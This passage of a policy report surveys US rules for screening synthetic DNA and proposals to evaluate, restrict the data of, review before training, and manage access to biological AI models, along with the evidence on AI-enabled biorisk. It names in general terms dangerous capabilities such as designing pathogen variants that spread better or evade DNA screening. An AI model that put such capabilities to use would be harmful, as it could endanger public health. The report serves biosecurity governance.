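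The stronger checks still apply only to purchases with a federal connection. Officials wrote that agencies should implement the policy in a way that encourages screening of all orders, but NTI found no detail or enforcement to support this. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, reports several biologists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. He worried that someone could still order short pieces of a dangerous sequence from several suppliers, and he expected a great deal of extra work for biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines.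 The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require it. She added that scientists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering it from scratch.

The new policy has replaced the old framework, but officials are phasing it in over 340 days, until October 2027. As of December 2026, grantees are still waiting for the deadlines after which they must buy from listed suppliers, and it is unclear which rules apply to them until then.

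### Proposals to cover every buyer

Only Congress could make the rule apply generally, without depending on grants. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to do this on January 29, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations on synthesis security. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026) explains that providers would have to screen both orders and customers. The duty would cover every provider selling to US customers, according to the Washington Examiner article, and the government would check compliance through audits and adversarial tests that try to get dangerous orders past the screening.

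This would remove the main weakness of the funding condition, since a private buyer would face the same checks as a university. It would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, which may be why major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole market. Foreign suppliers that wanted American customers would have a reason to screen too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that this market pressure could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. Foreign suppliers with no American customers could still choose not to screen.

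GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials published an open letter on June 3, 2026, calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. The signatories included AI executives, who have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would operate and pay for. But the case for screening doesn't depend on their motives, because screening works the same way whichever model someone used, even if the model's developer has lost control of the weights.

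By early December 2026, neither the Senate bill, S. 3741, nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. It also wants the law to cover sales to foreign customers and to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

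Even if Congress passed such a law, it would regulate the sale of DNA but not the release of AI models. The closest successor to Biden's reporting duty is an executive order of June 2026, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which do not depend on research grants, to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1.

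## Proposals to review biological AI models before release

DNA screening can stop someone from ordering a dangerous sequence, but the model that designed it may still be available to download. Several groups have therefore proposed reviewing biological AI models, which are trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins and genetic sequences. Most of the proposals borrow from the rules for dual-use research.

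In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, asked the public how to test chemical and biological AI models for dangerous abilities and reduce the risk of misuse. NIST's notice, *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), refers readers to the 2024 policy for the concept of dual-use biological research but borrows nothing else from it. The institute asked about evaluation methods, safeguards and datasets, and did not propose that anyone review a model.

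### From dangerous experiments to dangerous abilities

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and their co-authors have tried to turn the dual-use rules into something that evaluators could test. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, call dual-use research a "ready parallel" for the problem of keeping AI's benefits while preventing its misuse. They took the experimental outcomes listed in the 2024 policy and worked out what an AI model would have to do to help bring each one about. They call these abilities "capabilities of concern". Pannu and colleagues give at least one for every outcome, including:

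- for greater transmissibility, designing changes to a pathogen that help it spread and leave it otherwise fit;
- for a change of host, designing changes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one;
- for escape from detection, designing a sequence that works like a known one but looks different enough to get past DNA screening;
- for recreating a pandemic pathogen, guiding someone through the laboratory work or carrying it out automatically.

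A chatbot or an AI-controlled laboratory could have the last of these, so the list covers more than design tools.

Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test for abilities regardless of the pathogen involved, and they cite the NSABB's similar advice about experiments. They would start with the pandemic outcomes in the policy's Category 2, because a toxin or a pathogen that does not spread can harm only a limited number of people. In 2025 they counted only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity, as fully achieved and validated.

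In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) warned scientists against simply duplicating laboratory approaches, partly because several AI tools used together may create risks that the old categories miss.

### Testing a finished model

Many of the same researchers had already argued in the journal *Science* that such tests should be compulsory. In *AI and biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress let a federal agency send certain models for independent evaluation before release and impose safety measures if needed. They cited the oversight of dual-use research and the ethical rules for drug trials as precedents. The drug-trial rules apply even to companies that receive no government money.

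The law would cover models trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data, such as new data linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. As with Executive Order 14110, few biological models would reach the computing threshold, so the sensitive-data test would probably matter more. Anita Cicero, a co-author, told TIME that there had to be "some kind of floor", and the reviews she had in mind would include highly capable chatbots.

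Evaluators can test a chatbot by asking it questions and marking its answers. Testing a biological model is harder because it might produce a genetic sequence, and the only sure way to find out whether the sequence works is to build it. If the sequence were a design for a new pathogen, building it would create the danger the test was meant to prevent.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggested proxy tests. For example, evaluators could check whether an AI-controlled robot can make a harmless pathogen from scratch, as a guide to whether it could make a dangerous one. They would set a threshold in advance, such as the share of steps the AI automated. Some evaluations need no laboratory. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, adapted an existing computer benchmark for protein predictions. But a proxy is useful only if success on the harmless task predicts success on the dangerous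 one, which is hard to confirm safely.

After the tests, officials would decide whether to restrict the model, "with a presumption toward openness". They might require structured access, in which users send requests through an application programming interface (API).

### Controlling the training data

By the time anyone can evaluate a model, its developer has paid to train it and probably wants to publish. Two proposals from 2026 call for earlier action.

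Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data that would give a model dangerous abilities. They cite ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left certain viral data out of the training data. Both models did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses. When researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

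The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
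| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Data on variants that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they would submit code to run on the data and take away only checked results. The rules would apply to newly created data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

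Here the researchers treat the dual-use rules partly as an example of what to avoid. They repeat the familiar complaints that the standards are vague and the rules bind only grantees, and they also object that research funders and the institutions they fund do much of the oversight. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write objective rules for everyone, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

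The researchers acknowledge that the levels are still hypotheses. The levels rest on the assumption that a model needs detailed laboratory data about what a virus does in order to learn dangerous skills. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If that approach works widely, the higher levels would protect less than they appear to.

### Reviewing a model before training

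Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose the closest equivalent to reviewing a laboratory experiment. They would have developers go through a risk-benefit review before they train a model. The review has five parts:

1. A model enters review if its developers can reasonably expect it to have a capability of concern, or if they plan to train it on data from levels 1 to 4.
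2. Reviewers assess the risks, including how many pathogens the model might work on and whether it would do more than existing public models.
3. They assess the benefits, and ask whether a safer method could achieve the same thing.
4. They combine the two assessments into an overall score.
5. They recommend safeguards in proportion to the risk.

The safeguards could include leaving out some of the data, restricting access or, as a last resort, not building the model. Reviewers and the developer could also agree in advance on a condition for release. For example, the developer would release the model only to approved users if later tests showed that it could predict viable, high-fitness variants of viruses it had not been trained on.

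At a university, the lead scientist would flag the project with help from a review board. Funders could also flag it, and companies would use their own ethics boards. Hanke and colleagues want the process to begin voluntarily and, if it proves useful, become compulsory for models that could cause pandemic-level harm. They have not yet worked out a scoring system.

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, has produced some of what a scoring system would need. In September 2025, its European arm and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index for biological AI tools. The index covers eight types of tool and rates their abilities from "very low" to "critical". It addresses the same dangers as the dual-use rules but sorts them by type of tool. According to Hanke and colleagues, the index's first key recommendation is that developers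 and funders use the ratings before funding or building a tool, although RAND and its partner designed them for finished tools. Another 2025 RAND report, on dual-use laboratory research, offers a way to score benefits such as better vaccines or earlier warning of outbreaks. Hanke and colleagues would adapt this method for AI.

### Controlling who can use a model

Few developers of biological models restrict what users can do. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, suggest how developers could match access to risk. Sarah Carter also co-chaired the NSABB's working group on AI models. The framework, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published, has four levels:

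| Risk | Example of a model | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Covers many kinds of organism, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
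| 4. High | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new experimental data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

The simplest check covers a user's email address and institutional affiliation. To confirm that someone has a reason to use a tool, the developer might check a government identity card and look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also check the user's plans, perhaps by reading grant documents or calling a colleague.

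Carter and Butchello refer developers to the 2024 policy and the Fink report's seven experiments to help them judge risk, and they take examples of misuse from the RAND index. They borrow most of their user checks from DNA synthesis companies. Even level 2 would change common practice, because academics usually let anyone download a model's weights.

The two researchers based the framework on interviews, case studies and a workshop. That is reasonable evidence about what developers would tolerate, but it does not show how often an impostor would pass the legitimacy checks. Several interviewees also worried that these checks favour people at rich, established institutions. An API could help, because people without powerful computers or much programming skill could still use the model.

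### Where a model differs from an experiment

A laboratory committee judges a plan for a particular experiment, whereas developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. Hanke and colleagues reply that many biological models have a specific purpose from the start. Scientists built EVEscape, for example, to predict which viral mutations would evade immunity, so a reviewer could have seen the issue in the proposal. Experiments are uncertain too, and the 2024 policy already asked scientists to predict their results. This argument is good for specialised tools but much weaker for general biological models, as Hanke and colleagues partly concede, and for chatbots, which can develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended. Those models need testing after training, even if reviewers assessed the proposals beforehand.

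Another difference from scientific papers is that other people can train a model to do something new once its weights are public. Like a published paper, the model can't be recalled by then. The developers of the first Evo model left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data and then published the weights. Within weeks, according to the *Science* article, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of human viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that evaluators should allow for such changes, and that developers should limit access to models with serious unresolved risks. The 2026 data proposal goes further by restricting the data people would need for retraining, which might make it safer to publish some models openly. However, it wouldn't restrict the large amount of data that is already public. *From capability uplift to capability governance* recommends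 continuous assessment instead of a single review, though that can only help if somebody still controls the model.

The dual-use rules never solved the problem of how to cover private companies. The *Science* article proposes a law that applies regardless of who pays for the model. It predicted that industry would build a growing share of the leading models as computing costs rose. Hanke and colleagues observe that most developers of biological models are academics, and consider funding a good point at which to require review. Both could be right, since universities may build most of the models while companies build the most powerful ones. In that case, review through funders would cover many projects but miss some of the most powerful models.

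The evaluations can also be dangerous. Someone might learn how to make a virus more transmissible from a detailed test of whether a model can do it, and some companies have refused to publish their biological tests for this reason. Pannu and colleagues suggest proxy tests and a secure system through which developers could share evaluations with each other and with governments. The NSABB wanted a similar system for the bird flu papers in 2012, but no agency was willing to run it. Keeping tests secret also prevents outside scientists from checking them.

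### How strong is the evidence of danger?

Some experts doubt that officials know enough to regulate these models. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, responded to the *Science* proposal in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024). She said that people first needed to understand what the models could do.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made the most detailed version of this case. It reviewed the published research, including a RAND study with 45 participants. RAND randomly assigned groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI chatbot, then scored their plans for a biological attack. The groups with the chatbot did not score significantly higher. The study addressed the same problem as the dual-use rules, but it measured planning rather than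 outcomes such as greater transmissibility. An OpenAI trial with 100 people also found no significant difference. An earlier study had suggested that chatbots would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using only the internet.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that an attacker needs more than information. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the pathogen and release it, and much of the necessary skill comes from practice. They thought biological design tools were too unreliable, and too short of good data, to be an immediate threat. Several of them worked for AI companies, but they did not dismiss the risk, and they wanted better experiments and more attention to models built for biology.

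The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was similarly cautious. Its committee considered the use of AI to design molecules such as toxins, make existing pathogens more virulent, and design a virus from scratch. According to a figure in the report, models had only a limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease or spreads. The committee stressed that scientists still had to test AI designs in the laboratory.

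The committee recommended that officials decide in advance which developments would change the risk, watch for them and respond if they occurred. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) describes this as a pragmatic alternative to blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) explains that the committee treated data as the leading indicator of new abilities, so new data would be an obvious thing to watch.

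Some of this evidence is out of date. The chatbot trials used models such as GPT-4, which are far weaker than those of December 2026, so their results can't show that current chatbots are safe. Biological models have improved too. Hanke and colleagues report that scientists have used them to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and have begun to connect models to automated laboratories that can test designs and feed back the results. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that AI cannot design a virus, although a bacteriophage is much simpler than a human pandemic virus in the ways that matter here, since it does not have to infect people or spread between them.

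Other recent evidence supports the sceptics. Hanke and colleagues note that the AI-redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening software were not active enough in laboratory tests. They also say that most biological models pose no substantial risk. This is a strong argument against reviewing every model, but a weaker one against the narrow reviews that these researchers propose. Evaluations would also supply some of the evidence that Peppin and colleagues found missing. The main disagreement is about when to make review compulsory. Waiting for clearer evidence is riskier for models than for experiments, because a developer may publish the weights in the meantime.

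Not every safeguard has to be justified by the dangers of AI. In the CSET paper *Anticipating Biological Risk*, Batalis (2024) points out that pathogens can already cause great harm without AI, and argues that policymakers need a range of tools against biological threats from any source. She starts from biological risk in general rather than from the rules for dual-use research.

A model's limits may also reflect its developers' choices. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that Evo could not generate the genomes of viruses that threaten humans, because its developers had kept those viruses and similar ones out of its training data. Brian Hie, one of the scientists involved, said they wanted to be "extra careful". Moritz Hanke praised the decision, adding that such developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing". The 2026 policy, which had come out shortly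 before the article, contained no guidance for them.
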